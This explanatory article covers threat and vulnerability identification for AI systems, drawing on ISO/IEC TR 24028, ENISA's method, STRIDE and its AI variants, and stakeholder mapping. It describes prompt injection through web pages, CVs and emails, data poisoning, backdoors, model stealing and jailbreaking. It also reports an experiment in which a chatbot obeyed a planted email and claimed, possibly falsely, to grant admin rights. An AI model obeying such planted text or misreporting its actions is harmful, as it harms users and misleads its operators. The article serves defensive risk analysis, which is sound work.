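# Threat and vulnerability identification for AI systems

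## What is threat and vulnerability identification, and why does it come before controls?

Threat and vulnerability identification is the part of an AI risk assessment in which a team works out what could go wrong with a system, before choosing controls such as filters, access rules and human review. The team first asks who has a stake in the system, what those people value in it and what broadly worries them. It then looks for the specific weaknesses and events that could make those worries come true. The result is a list of problems, each tied to a part of the system and to somebody who would be harmed. Much of the practice comes from information security, where analysts have long listed what they have to protect before buying defences. It also covers AI failures that need no attacker, such as bias or unpredictability.

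A team can easily choose a control before identifying the system's threats and vulnerabilities, and so leave some of them unaddressed. Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their bookings, looks up hotels' web pages and the company's refund policy, and pays out small refunds. Someone on the team has read about strangers talking chatbots into misbehaving, so the company buys an input filter, which checks each customer's message and blocks those that look like attacks. The filter works, but three other problems remain. A hotel owner can write an instruction into the hotel's web page, and that text reaches the chatbot without passing through the filter. A contractor can read customers' card numbers in the chat logs. And the refund policy on file is last year's, so the chatbot refuses refunds to customers who are entitled to them.

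The case is invented, but its parts are fairly ordinary. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a survey of threats by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives the theft of card data through chatbots as an example of what criminals might try. The team's mistake was buying a filter before anyone asked what it would protect and for whom.

### The parts of an AI system

A machine-learning model is a mathematical construct that turns input data into a prediction. Its parameters are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these numbers. In the simplest case, an algorithm feeds the model examples from the training data, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Anyone who can alter the training data can therefore alter the model. Inference means using the trained model on new input.

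A language model is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt, which is everything in its input. Developers often add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt so that the model can use facts missing from its training data. They may also connect tools, which are programs the model can call to take actions such as sending an email or paying a refund. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools and has some freedom to choose the steps.

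Retrieval puts a hotel owner's words into the same prompt as the travel company's instructions, and the model may follow those words as if they came from the company. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Because the model can also use the refund tool, a bad output can then result in a payment.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary follows the ISO/IEC technical report TR 24028, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020). National standards organisations agree on international standards through ISO and IEC. TR 24028 does not define "high-level concern", "challenge" or "residual risk", so the definitions of those terms here are working definitions.

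- A *stakeholder* is anyone who can affect the system, anyone whom the system affects, and anyone who believes that it affects them. The travel company's customers and staff qualify, and so do the hotel owners and the contractor.
- An *asset* is anything that has value to a stakeholder. Card numbers are assets, and so are the model, the refund budget and the company's reputation.
- A *high-level concern* is a broad worry, such as safety or accountability, that nobody has yet tied to a specific event or component.
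- A *challenge* is a source of failure that needs no attacker. Bias is one, and so is a poor specification. The stale refund policy belongs here.
- A *threat* is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm systems, organisations or people. The person, group or system that could carry it out, on purpose or by accident, is the threat actor.
- A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a particular system that lets a threat take effect.
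- *Risk* combines how likely an incident is with how badly it would hurt the stakeholders. The formal definition in TR 24028 is broader, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and takes in good surprises as well as bad ones.
- A *control* is a measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful.
- *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

A customer (stakeholder) who uses the chatbot values her card number (asset) and worries about her privacy (high-level concern). She is at risk because a dishonest hotel owner could plant an instruction in a web page (threat), and the model follows text from such pages as if the company had written it (vulnerability). A careless specification that has the chatbot keep every chat in full (challenge) makes the damage worse. The company can strip out card numbers before the model receives them (control), but the same trick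 might still expose her travel dates (residual risk).

The line between a threat and a challenge is less sharp than it looks in the list. The definition of a threat doesn't require malice, and ENISA includes unintentional damage and malfunctions among its threats. An employee who corrupts a dataset by mistake usually counts as a threat actor, whereas bias already in the data counts as a challenge. Teams will classify some cases differently, but this does little harm as long as they record them.

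ISO/IEC also define a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset "or control", so a filter can itself have vulnerabilities, and a team that buys one needs to examine it too.

### The order in ISO/IEC TR 24028

TR 24028 follows the order of the questions above. Clause 6 covers the types of stakeholder, then their assets, then their values. Clause 7 covers high-level concerns under two headings, one for responsibility, accountability and governance and the other for safety. Clause 8 covers vulnerabilities, threats and challenges, and clause 9 covers mitigation.

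Clause 8 has nine parts after its introduction, and only the first two cover security and privacy threats. The other seven deal mostly with failures that can happen without an attacker: bias, unpredictability, opaqueness, hardware faults, and mistakes in how people specify, build and use a system.

TR 24028 is a survey and doesn't require teams to work through its clauses in order. The closest it comes to a procedure is a passage on risk management that follows ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. It describes a process that starts with identifying stakeholders and their vulnerable assets and values, then moves to assessing the risks and deciding how to treat them. It also describes how an organisation can get from top-level objectives, such as fairness or security, to controls. The organisation translates each objective into "control objectives", which typically correspond to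 vulnerabilities, pitfalls or expected threats. It then lists possible controls for each control objective and, for each control, picks guidelines that suit its policy and circumstances.

At the travel company, the chain might run from fairness (the objective), to the danger of quoting an outdated policy (the control objective), to an expiry date on every policy file (the control), to a rule about who renews the files and when (the guideline). The input filter was a control added before anyone had set an objective or a control objective.

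### Whose assets?

TR 24028 defines an asset by its value to "a stakeholder", which explains why stakeholders come first. ISO/IEC adapted this definition from an older standard, its *Information technology — Security techniques — Systems Security Engineering — Capability Maturity Model® (SSE-CMM®)* (2008), where the wording was "the organization".

Under the older wording, the analyst knows from the start that the assets to list are those of one organisation, and can ask its managers what they would hate to lose. Under the newer wording, the analyst must identify the stakeholders before starting the list, because each one may have assets that nobody inside the company would have named. For example, a refund is an asset to the customer but a cost to the company, which saves money when its chatbot wrongly refuses one. A list of only the organisation's assets could therefore omit refunds and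 still be correct.

Before TR 24028, the 2012 standard ISO/IEC 27032 had already loosened the definition of an asset to include value to "an individual, an organization or a government", according to the blog post *What is an 'information asset'?* (2019). ENISA also defines an asset by its value to an individual or organisation. TR 24028's term "stakeholder" is broader than either because it includes informal groups and people who only believe that the system affects them.

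The edit is also incomplete. TR 24028 still defines "value" as the beliefs an organisation adheres to and the standards it seeks to observe, and "harm" as injury to health or damage to property or the environment. Read strictly, these definitions make a ruined reputation a lost asset but not a harm. A team that adopts them should probably read both words in their ordinary, wider sense, or the stakeholders included by the first edit will be excluded again later. The 2008 standard also remains in force, as ISO confirmed in 2026, so organisations can cite a current document for either definition of an asset.

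ISO still lists TR 24028 as published in the catalogue of its AI committee, which showed no project to revise it as of June 2026. The report is dated, however. The security threats it names are data poisoning (placing harmful examples in the training data), adversarial attacks (inputs altered so that the model errs), model stealing and attacks on hardware, and it has no heading for prompt injection. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), was published in October 2026 and also helps identify what needs protection. It comes from a different committee and covers security threats, so it is a poor substitute for the parts of TR 24028 on bias or bad specifications. The AI committee is also drafting a document on risks in generative AI.

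### ENISA's five steps

ENISA set out something closer to a working method. It is a form of threat modelling, the structured analysis of a system's design to find what could go wrong, for which STRIDE is among the best-known schemes. It has five steps:

1. Objectives: decide which security properties the system should have. The traditional ones are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and ENISA add others that matter more for AI, such as robustness, explainability and accountability.
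2. Survey: map the system, its components, how they interact, and the outside systems on which they depend.
3. Assets: pick out the critical assets that need protection.
4. Threats: identify what could make those assets fall short of the objectives in step 1.
5. Vulnerabilities: determine whether this system is in fact open to those threats, usually by checking it against existing attacks.

ENISA identified 74 threats by considering how assets could fail, singly and in groups, and comparing those failures with the security properties. ENISA largely left the fifth step, vulnerability identification, undone, reasoning that it needs a specific use case. That seems right. A company can take a list of threats from a public document, but it has to examine its own system to find its vulnerabilities. The step's reliance on existing attacks is a weakness, because a system can show no vulnerabilities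 to those attacks and still be open to one that nobody has tried yet.

Both orders put assets before threats, but ISO/IEC begin with people and ENISA with properties of the system. TR 24028 has a stage for high-level concerns between assets and threats. The nearest equivalent in ENISA's method is step 1, which includes safety and accountability as properties to secure. ENISA look for threats and then test for vulnerabilities, while ISO/IEC put both in one clause along with challenges. ENISA stop before mitigation and leave controls to later risk assessments that take account of where and how an organisation uses the system.

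The two orders are good at catching different failures at the travel company. ENISA's survey step suits the hotel page, because mapping how outside text reaches the prompt makes it fairly obvious that the text bypasses the filter. TR 24028 has no clause devoted to such a map. The wrongly refused refunds are harder to find with ENISA's method. Its definition of an asset can include a customer's refund, but none of its five steps involves asking customers what they stand to lose. A sensible team would combine the two, using the stakeholders' answers to set the objectives in ENISA's step 1.

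### Why identify first?

A control makes some threat to some asset less likely or less harmful. Its value is therefore the amount of risk it removes, which nobody can estimate without knowing the threats and the assets. The invented figures below for the travel company illustrate this.

| Problem | Incidents a year | Loss per incident | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks typed by customers | 10 | £200 | £2,000 |
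| Instructions hidden in hotel pages | 2 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Refunds wrongly refused | 300 | £40 | £12,000 |

The total is £24,000. A filter that stops nine in ten typed attacks removes £1,800 of it, or 7.5%. The vendor's figure of 90% would be true, but the company would learn very little from it about its own position.

The size of the risk also depends on whose losses count. Customers bear the losses in the third row. If the company counts only its own losses, the total falls to £12,000 and the same filter seems to remove 15% of the risk, twice the share it removes when customers' losses are included. A team therefore has to identify stakeholders before it calculates the risk. Real teams seldom have numbers this clean, and many harms can't sensibly be priced, but leaving out customers' losses would distort a ranking into "high" and "low" in the same way.

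Every organisation has some residual risk, and accepting it can be reasonable. But the travel company never decided to accept the risks from the hotel pages or the stale policy, because it did not know about them. If it had drawn up the list first and then bought only the filter, its chatbot would have been just as exposed, but someone would have chosen that exposure and could be asked to defend the choice.

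There is a fair case for putting some baseline controls in place at once, so that the system isn't left unprotected while the analysis runs. Identification also continues after the first analysis. ISO/IEC describe risk management as subject to continuous testing and review, and ENISA call the mapping of AI assets an ongoing task. One reason to revisit the list of threats and vulnerabilities is that controls can add new ones. If an outside supplier runs the travel company's filter, every message a customer types now passes through that supplier's computers, including messages that contain card numbers.

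## How does it differ from conventional threat modelling?

ENISA's five steps belong to a tradition that security analysts developed for ordinary software, where programmers write the rules that a program follows. Analysts often organise the work around four questions, which Infosecurity Magazine takes from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is building, how that could fail or come to harm, how to respond, and whether the response was adequate. They usually answer the first question with a diagram and the second with the help of a list of threat types, such as STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created at Microsoft in 1999.

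### STRIDE on a small web service

Suppose the travel company also runs a website, with no AI in it, where customers change the dates of their bookings. An analyst draws it as a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside systems that exchange data with the service, the programs that process the data, the places that store it, and arrows for how it moves. The customer's browser sends a change request (a booking number and a new date) to the web server. The server sends a query to the bookings database, gets the updated record back and returns a confirmation to the browser.

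The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. One runs between the browser and the server, because the company controls the server but anyone could be using the browser. The change request crosses that line, so it is a good place to start, and the analyst asks about all six STRIDE categories. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) explains that each category stands for the violation of one security property.

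| Threat | Property at stake | What could happen to the change request |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A stranger logs in with a stolen password and sends the request as the customer |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone on the same café network alters the new date on its way to the server |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The customer denies having asked for the change, and the company kept no log |
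| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper reads the booking number |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of junk requests keeps real customers out |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer edits the request so that the server gives him a clerk's powers over every booking |

The analyst repeats this for the other arrows. A fairly inexperienced team can find most of the standard problems this way, because the categories list much of what the team would otherwise have to remember.

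STRIDE also has well-known weaknesses, which *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) describes while proposing a rival method. STRIDE produces too many threats. Asking six questions about each of fifteen arrows makes ninety questions, and software can generate them automatically. *Vulnerabilities of the Open Platform Communication Unified Architecture Protocol* (2022), a study of an industrial communication protocol, summarised the main 30 of the 88 threats that Microsoft's threat modelling tool produced. STRIDE has no way of its own to rank threats. Microsoft had a companion scoring scheme, DREAD, but analysts' scores proved too subjective.

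The results also depend on the quality of the diagram, because nobody asks about an arrow that is missing from it. In *PHANTOM-B*, Adam Shostack (2026), who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, recalls a student in a class who judged a diagram drawn by a language model to be "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries. Beyer adds that STRIDE is little help against people who use their legitimate powers to do harm, such as a corrupt administrator who has no need to elevate his privileges.

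All of this applies to an AI system too, since most of it is ordinary software. The differences start with the model.

### Whoever supplies the data shapes the logic

A customer who types a strange date into a booking site changes one record, but not the rules programmers wrote for handling dates. If the booking company trains a model on its clerks' past refund decisions and lets it decide new claims, those past decisions determine the rules. A clerk who relabels enough old claims from one hotel as "pay" may train the model to pay that hotel's guests, and a reviewer who read every line of the code would find nothing wrong.

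Poisoning of this kind may not take many examples. Shostack, citing a 2025 experiment, puts the number at roughly 250 documents for language models of very different sizes.

A trained model also carries traces of its training data. Marchal and colleagues describe membership inference attacks, in which the attacker learns how a model behaves differently on records that were used to train it, and uses the difference to tell, for example, whether a particular person's medical record was in the training set. An analyst who doesn't know that models leak in this way has no reason to include a data flow from the training data to the public.

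The diagram therefore has to start earlier than a website's would, with the collection and labelling of the data. A company should examine each supplier of training data about as closely as it would a programmer who can edit the code.

### Instructions and data arrive as the same text

Ordinary software had a similar problem, called SQL injection, and largely solved it. Many websites once built database queries by pasting a visitor's text into a command written in SQL, the language of most databases. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL where the site expected a booking number could make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they send the command with a gap in it and send the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never run the text as part of the command.

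David C (2025), an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance between the two faults misleads many web security specialists. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. A parameterised query keeps commands separate from data in a database, but a language model has no equivalent. It receives commands and data as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, or mark which passages are data. Both help somewhat, but neither creates the separation that a database has, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

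David C suggests viewing a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. With a language model, he recommends assuming that the confusion will happen and limiting the consequences.

This changes the vulnerability step. For a website, the analyst checks whether each form is open to SQL injection and may find that none are. For a language model that reads outside text, the analyst can assume it is vulnerable to prompt injection and go straight to the consequences. David C measures these by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. At the travel company, that means considering what a dishonest hotel owner would do if he could pay out refunds himself.

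### A weakness can be a matter of odds

Many flaws in ordinary software are mistakes that a programmer can find and correct, after which the attack no longer works. Some weaknesses of models don't come from such mistakes. For example, an attacker can steal a model by sending it queries, recording the answers and training a copy on them. Marchal and colleagues report that researchers copied a model of credit risk in under ten minutes with 1,150 legitimate queries of the kind the service existed to answer. The owner can make copying harder, perhaps by returning only a decision instead of a probability, but cannot remove the weakness without switching the service off.

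An experiment with a small chatbot illustrates what this does to testing. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, built a chatbot in a sandbox on Llama-3-8b, an open model from Meta, and let it read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts in five categories and ran each three times, because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. About 80% of the attacks worked. They then stripped markup from the documents that the chatbot retrieved and wrapped each email in tags to mark it as data, and the figure fell to about 15%. (The published rates must be rounded, since 15% of 150 runs is 22.5.)

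A fall from 80% to 15% sounds like most of a solution. But suppose an attacker can try ten times, and each try succeeds with a probability of 15% regardless of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

An attacker with ten tries against the protected chatbot is then about as likely to succeed as one with a single try against the unprotected chatbot. Real attempts aren't independent, but attackers learn from their failures, so the calculation doesn't obviously overstate their chances.

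A team therefore needs to record more than whether a system is vulnerable. It needs the attack's success rate, the conditions under which it measured that rate, and an estimate of how many tries an attacker would get. It also has to repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

### Harm without an attacker, and to people outside

Suppose a recruiter's CV-screening model has learned from past hiring to prefer men. An analyst who applies STRIDE to the system may find nothing, because the CVs come from the people named on them and are unaltered, the logs are complete, no data leaks, the service stays up and nobody exceeds their permissions. Women still lose interviews because of the model's bias. STRIDE's categories describe misuse of the system, so a team that wants to catch bias or ordinary errors needs another list as well.

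The diagram may leave out the person harmed, because it shows only parties that exchange data with the system. If a chatbot falsely tells a customer that a named tour guide has a criminal record, the guide has exchanged no data with the chatbot. Even an analyst who remembers such people may describe the harm from the company's side. Shostack, who does treat bias as a threat, divides it into three threats "to your business": bad answers, a reputation for bad answers, and breaking the law. A rejected applicant's loss is included only if it falls under one of those. A team needs a list of affected people that doesn't depend on the diagram.

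Ordinary software can also harm outsiders without an attacker, for example by billing someone wrongly. But judging or describing people is a large part of many AI systems' purpose, so this gap in the method matters more for them.

### Parts that somebody else built

Most organisations that use a large model rent it over the internet or download and adapt it, rather than training one from scratch. The model is then a consumed asset, meaning one that somebody else made. The assumption that one organisation owns everything in the diagram was already failing before language models arrived, because ordinary software also depends on outside components. Beyer points out that attackers have used a compromised update system to ship a malicious update with a valid signature.

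A model is harder to check than a software library. A buyer can confirm that she received the file the supplier published, but this doesn't show that the file is sound. Marchal and colleagues note that nobody can specify a model's correct behaviour for every possible input, so there is no complete standard to test against. Researchers have also planted backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's output, and found that they survived retraining for another task.

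A team can still draw an outside model as a box on the far side of a trust boundary. The team should record inside the box what it doesn't know about the model, such as where the training data came from. Shostack observes that people who call a language model they didn't train exert much of their influence through their choice of supplier.

### Two methods called STRIDE-AI

Two unrelated teams have adapted STRIDE to AI under the same name. The older method, *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021), predates the current wave of chatbots and covers machine learning in general. Mauri and Damiani start from the assets that a team creates while building a model, such as requirements, raw data, labelled data, validation data, test cases and the model's outputs, and ask how each can fail. For example, raw data fails when it doesn't represent the population. Validation data, which developers use to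 decide when to stop training, fails if somebody modifies it, and even one altered item may end training too early. They then match each failure to the security property it damages, which identifies the corresponding STRIDE threat.

A longer version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022), bases the first stage on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an established engineering technique for listing how each part of a product can fail and the effects of each failure.

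The worked example is a European solar energy company that predicts equipment failures. Sensors at a power station send readings to a logger card, which signs them. The company's own platform labels the readings and streams them to an outside platform, which trains the model. For this stream of training data, the method gives two properties, authenticity and integrity, and derives two threats from them, spoofing and tampering.

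The next stage is a threat tree, a diagram that breaks a threat down into the ways an attacker could carry it out. Tampering has two branches. An attacker could inject false readings, or flip the labels on genuine ones so that "about to fail" becomes "healthy". The logger's signature rules out the first branch but not the second, because the company adds the labels after the logger has signed. The tree is useful here because someone who knew only that the data was signed could easily have marked it as safe.

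The ranking is less convincing. Mauri and Damiani score the two threats with DREAD, though they acknowledge that it gives inconsistent results and that experts no longer recommend relying on it alone. Spoofing averages 4.0 out of 10 and tampering 4.4. If another analyst had rated the potential damage from tampering at 5 instead of 7, the two threats would have tied.

The newer method, by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, is for generative AI, chiefly language models. The analyst draws the data flows, tags certain crossings as "probabilistic trust boundaries", applies a revised STRIDE table at each one, builds attack trees and picks mitigations by risk score. The table below compares the two sets of definitions, with an assessment of whether each would lead an analyst to a threat that ordinary STRIDE would miss.

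| STRIDE threat | Property in Mauri and Damiani | Reading in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | New threat or new name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The output verifiably comes from the model | A fake service poses as a trusted model and collects prompts | New name |
| Tampering | No unauthorised party changes or adds to information used in the model's life | Poisoned data or a poisoned model | Same threat in a new place |
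| Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Missing records hide where an output came from | Mostly a new name |
| Information disclosure | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Repeated queries recover training data | New threat |
| Denial of service | The model's outputs are useful and distinct from random noise | Inputs designed to waste computing power | New in the older method, mostly familiar in the newer |
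| Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its safety training | New threat, awkward fit |

The difference is strongest in the information disclosure row. In ordinary STRIDE, an attacker gets hold of data he isn't allowed to see, whereas here he infers training data from answers he is allowed to see. Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality by comparing a model *F*, trained on a set of labelled examples *f*, with a second model *F′*, trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, where a random example *r* replaces one example *e*. The training set is confidential if somebody who observes *F* can infer no more about *e* than somebody who observes *F′*. Some models fail this by construction. A nearest-neighbour model labels each new case by copying the label of the most similar training example, so anyone who receives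 the model also receives the training set.

Their definition of availability also covers failures that involve no attacker, which ordinary STRIDE leaves out. Under this definition, a server that answers every request promptly with nonsense is unavailable, even though it would usually count as available.

The mapping has gaps. Mauri and Damiani report that some companies have released biased raw data in the hope that competitors would train on it. Their definition of integrity doesn't cover this, because a company editing its own data isn't an "unauthorised" party. Their full table for the solar company lists no disclosure threat for any of its nine assets, not even the model's parameters, despite the care they took over confidentiality. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024) object in *ADMIn* that an analysis of every asset in development may suit the firms that build AI better than those that only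 use it. For example, a company that rents a model has no validation data to examine.

The newer method's main novelties are harder to assess. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz don't define a probabilistic trust boundary, but the term most naturally means a boundary guarded only by a model, which stops some attacks and lets others through. David C advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions deterministically, so it is useful to tag the boundaries that have none.

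Reading elevation of privilege as jailbreaking seems to me​ntion two different things at once. A user who coaxes a chatbot into writing something forbidden has broken a rule, but he has no more access than before. In the experiment's own example, a planted email tells the chatbot to make its sender an administrator. That is elevation of privilege in the original sense, and a team that swapped the old definition for the new one might stop looking for it. (The described set-up doesn't connect the chatbot to any user accounts, so its claim to have complied, and the passwords it printed, may be made up.)

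Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's method correctly predicted that indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants text for the model to read, would be a critical risk. But prompt injection was already at the top of the best-known public list of attacks on language models, so a team without a special method would probably have tested for it too.

### Does AI need a new method?

According to Infosecurity Magazine, AI challenges all four of the basic questions. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz go further and claim that traditional threat modelling targets faults that don't carry over to machine learning. Many professional threat modellers disagree and think the existing method works and only needs a new list of threats.

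A disagreement over an attack on X-ray images supports the second view. In 2019 Microsoft published a catalogue of machine learning failures that included eleven kinds of attack. In one, the attacker adds faint noise to an X-ray image so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal, which Microsoft said required no special privileges. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) responded with a sketch of the system. The altered image has no effect unless it gets back into the hospital's image store, and writing to that store does require special privileges. The attack is tampering, and an ordinary diagram shows where to block it. The same post called Microsoft's advice to "change the way you view trust boundaries" puzzling, since it seemed to amount to adding the sources of training data to the boundaries one already tracks.

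The post also conceded that STRIDE alone would probably not lead an analyst to the X-ray attack without special training. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue that existing methods are general enough to apply to any system, and that the early steps carry over unchanged, but that security experts lack knowledge of how models fail. Methods like STRIDE draw on decades of recorded attacks on ordinary software, and machine learning has no such record yet.

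The six questions can be tested on the travel company's chatbot, at the arrow that carries text from a hotel's web page into the prompt. There is no spoofing, because the page really is the hotel's. It is hard to call the hotel owner's edit tampering, because he may write what he likes on his own page. Elevation of privilege does fit, since he would gain the use of the refund tool, but an analyst will see this only if they know that the model may obey text on a web page.

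This suggests that a list of such facts would do more good than a new way of drawing diagrams, and several people have reached the same conclusion. Kumar and colleagues keep the two conventional parts, a model of the system and a list of threats. Their system model is a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, from which an analyst deletes whatever doesn't apply. Their list contains attacks on data, models and inputs drawn from research papers. Privacy specialists had earlier done something similar with LINDDUN, which has STRIDE's structure but privacy categories of its own. Beyer concludes from LINDDUN that the analysis comes from the categories rather than the diagramming.

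Shostack's own answer has become more definite. The 2020 post left open whether attacks on machine learning were best treated as subsets of STRIDE or needed a new model. By 2026 he had written a separate list for language models, PHANTOM-B, whose letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation (treating the model as a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He applies it only to the parts of the system that contain or call a language model. STRIDE still covers the whole system, and the data-flow diagram needs no extension. A later post on the Shostack + Friends Blog adds that the four questions work equally well for a web app or a downloaded model.

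The case for the existing method is persuasive for the diagram and the four questions, but weaker for the categories. Most of the eight entries in Shostack's list can cause harm without an attacker, and STRIDE has no natural place for hallucination or over-reliance. The fourth question is also harder to answer when the best available defence works 85% of the time. Those who call for a new method are right about these points, but neither requires replacing the existing one.

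A longer list of threats can still miss some, as the chatbot's outdated refund policy shows. The closest categories in PHANTOM-B are training issues and over-reliance, but the outdated policy was in the retrieval files, not the training data, and an employee who checked the chatbot's answers against the same file would have agreed with them.

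## Who are the stakeholders, and how are they mapped?

A team can start from a published list of roles to find the people a data-flow diagram leaves out. ENISA compiled one such list by following a machine-learning system from design to daily use and noting who takes part.

Designers plan the system and developers write its software. Data engineers collect records from different sources, clean them and store them, and data scientists interpret the data and help build models from it. Data owners are often businesses with records of their own. Some are brokers, who sell data to others, and ENISA mentions reports of "shadow" brokers who gather people's data without their knowledge. Model providers supply models they have already trained, sometimes as an online service, and other outside firms supply software libraries and specialised hardware. End users include companies, consumers and the general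 public.

ISO/IEC 22989, whose full title is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), sorts stakeholders by their relationship to the AI system instead of by job. URM Consulting, a firm that advises companies on standards, gives short definitions of the roles:

- A *provider* offers products or services that use AI.
- A *producer* designs, develops, tests and deploys AI systems.
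- A *customer* uses them.
- A *partner* carries out specific tasks for a producer, such as part of the development.
- A *subject* is anyone whom the system affects, which can include workers and vulnerable people.
- *Relevant authorities* are policy makers and regulators.

Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, points out that one organisation can hold several roles at once. Suppose a recruitment firm screens CVs for employers. It buys a trained model from a supplier and retrains it on past applications, which a contractor has labelled "interview" or "reject". The firm is the supplier's customer, a producer because it retrains the model, and a provider because it sells the screening to employers. If it saw itself only as a customer, it might assume that someone else was responsible for the quality of the labels.

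### People who never use the system

ENISA's list covers people who are "actively engaged" in the life of the system. It has no obvious place for a woman whom the model rejects, because she did not design, sell or use the system, even though she may lose more than anyone on the list. ISO/IEC 22989 classifies her as an AI subject.

The recruitment firm might have six recruiters and screen 5,000 applicants a year, so subjects would far outnumber users. The security consultancy Pivot Point Security (2025) calls the subject and the relevant authority "less typical" roles, which is true for the businesses it advises because they seldom occupy either. A team that starts by identifying its own organisation's role can get that role right and still leave out most of the people concerned.

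A team can use a newer standard, ISO/IEC 5339, to quickly check its stakeholder list. According to *New International Standard for AI Application, Development and Use (ISO/IEC 5339:2024)*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the standard describes an AI application from the perspectives of "make", "use" and "impact", and counts the community among the stakeholders. A list is probably incomplete if it includes nobody who is there only because the system affects them.

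Current applicants are the most obvious subjects, but the firm's training data also describes people who applied years ago and don't know that their CVs were used to train a model. Many CVs name referees, who agreed to vouch for a friend but didn't agree to be included in a dataset. Some people will never apply because they see that the firm uses automated screening and assume it will reject them. They are stakeholders too, since a stakeholder can be someone who only believes that the system affects them. The firm will have no record of them.

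ENISA give a legal reason for looking this widely. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, requires security measures to match the risk to people's rights and freedoms. ENISA conclude that the "asset" to protect is people's unconstrained exercise of their rights, as well as the information itself. However, they leave the ethics of AI out of scope and don't apply this idea to their list of actors.

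### Filling in the map

A list of names is only the start. The team also needs to know what each stakeholder values, what access they have, what they could lose and whether they could cause harm. The following procedure should work for most systems:

1. Go through the life of the system and name whoever does each job. Write down the actual firms, because "third parties" is too vague to investigate.
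2. Take each kind of output and ask whom it describes, judges or otherwise affects.
3. Trace the data back to the people it describes.
4. Fill in a row of the table for each stakeholder.
5. Ask the stakeholders, or people who can speak for them, to correct their rows. Mark any entry that nobody has confirmed as a guess.
6. Compare the rows and record where one stakeholder's interests conflict with another's.

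For the recruitment firm, a first draft might look like this.

| Stakeholder | What they value | Access | What they could lose | Could they cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | A fair hearing, privacy, a reason for any rejection | They write the text that the model reads | A job, control of their personal data | Yes, by hiding instructions in a CV |
| The firm's recruiters | Good shortlists, their professional judgement | They see every CV and score and can overrule the model | Skills, perhaps their jobs | Yes, by leaking CVs or by accepting every score unread |
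| Employers | Capable staff, a lawful process | They see the shortlist | Good candidates, money in legal claims | Yes, by asking for criteria that favour one group |
| Model supplier | Trade secrets, sales | It built the model and can update it | The model's commercial value, if someone copies it | Yes, through a faulty or tampered update |
| Labelling contractor | The contract, quick work | It reads past applications and chooses the labels | The contract | Yes, through careless or dishonest labels |
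| Past applicants | Privacy | None | Privacy, if the model leaks their details | Hardly |
| Referees | Privacy, reputation | None | Privacy, their standing with employers | Hardly |

A team can easily write "none" in the access column for applicants, who have no account on the system, and miss that their words go straight into the model's input. That is all prompt injection requires, so the last column applies to everyone, including the people the team is trying to protect. A stakeholder can do harm by accident, so an entry in that column isn't an accusation.

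A security team would be most likely to omit the bottom two rows, past applicants and referees, because they have no access and so can't attack anything. But they still have something to lose, and because they have no contact with the firm, they are unlikely to complain about a problem before it becomes serious.

### When two stakeholders want opposite things

An applicant wants to know exactly why the model rejected her. The supplier worries that detailed explanations will help a competitor copy its model. Both concerns are legitimate, and for a simple model the conflict is easy to work out.

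Suppose the model gives each application a score

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact from the CV, such as years of experience, each w is the weight that the model gives to that fact, and b is a constant. A competitor who receives only scores has n + 1 unknown numbers to find, so he needs n + 1 suitably varied applications. With 20 facts, that means 21 applications. If the firm also explains how much each fact contributed, it gives him every product wᵢxᵢ. He knows each xᵢ, because he wrote the CV, so he can divide to find the weight. A single explanation then gives him all the weights, provided none of his xs is zero, and he can subtract the contributions from the score to find b.

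Most modern models aren't this simple, and copying one takes many more queries. But a competitor still learns more from a detailed explanation than from the decision alone.

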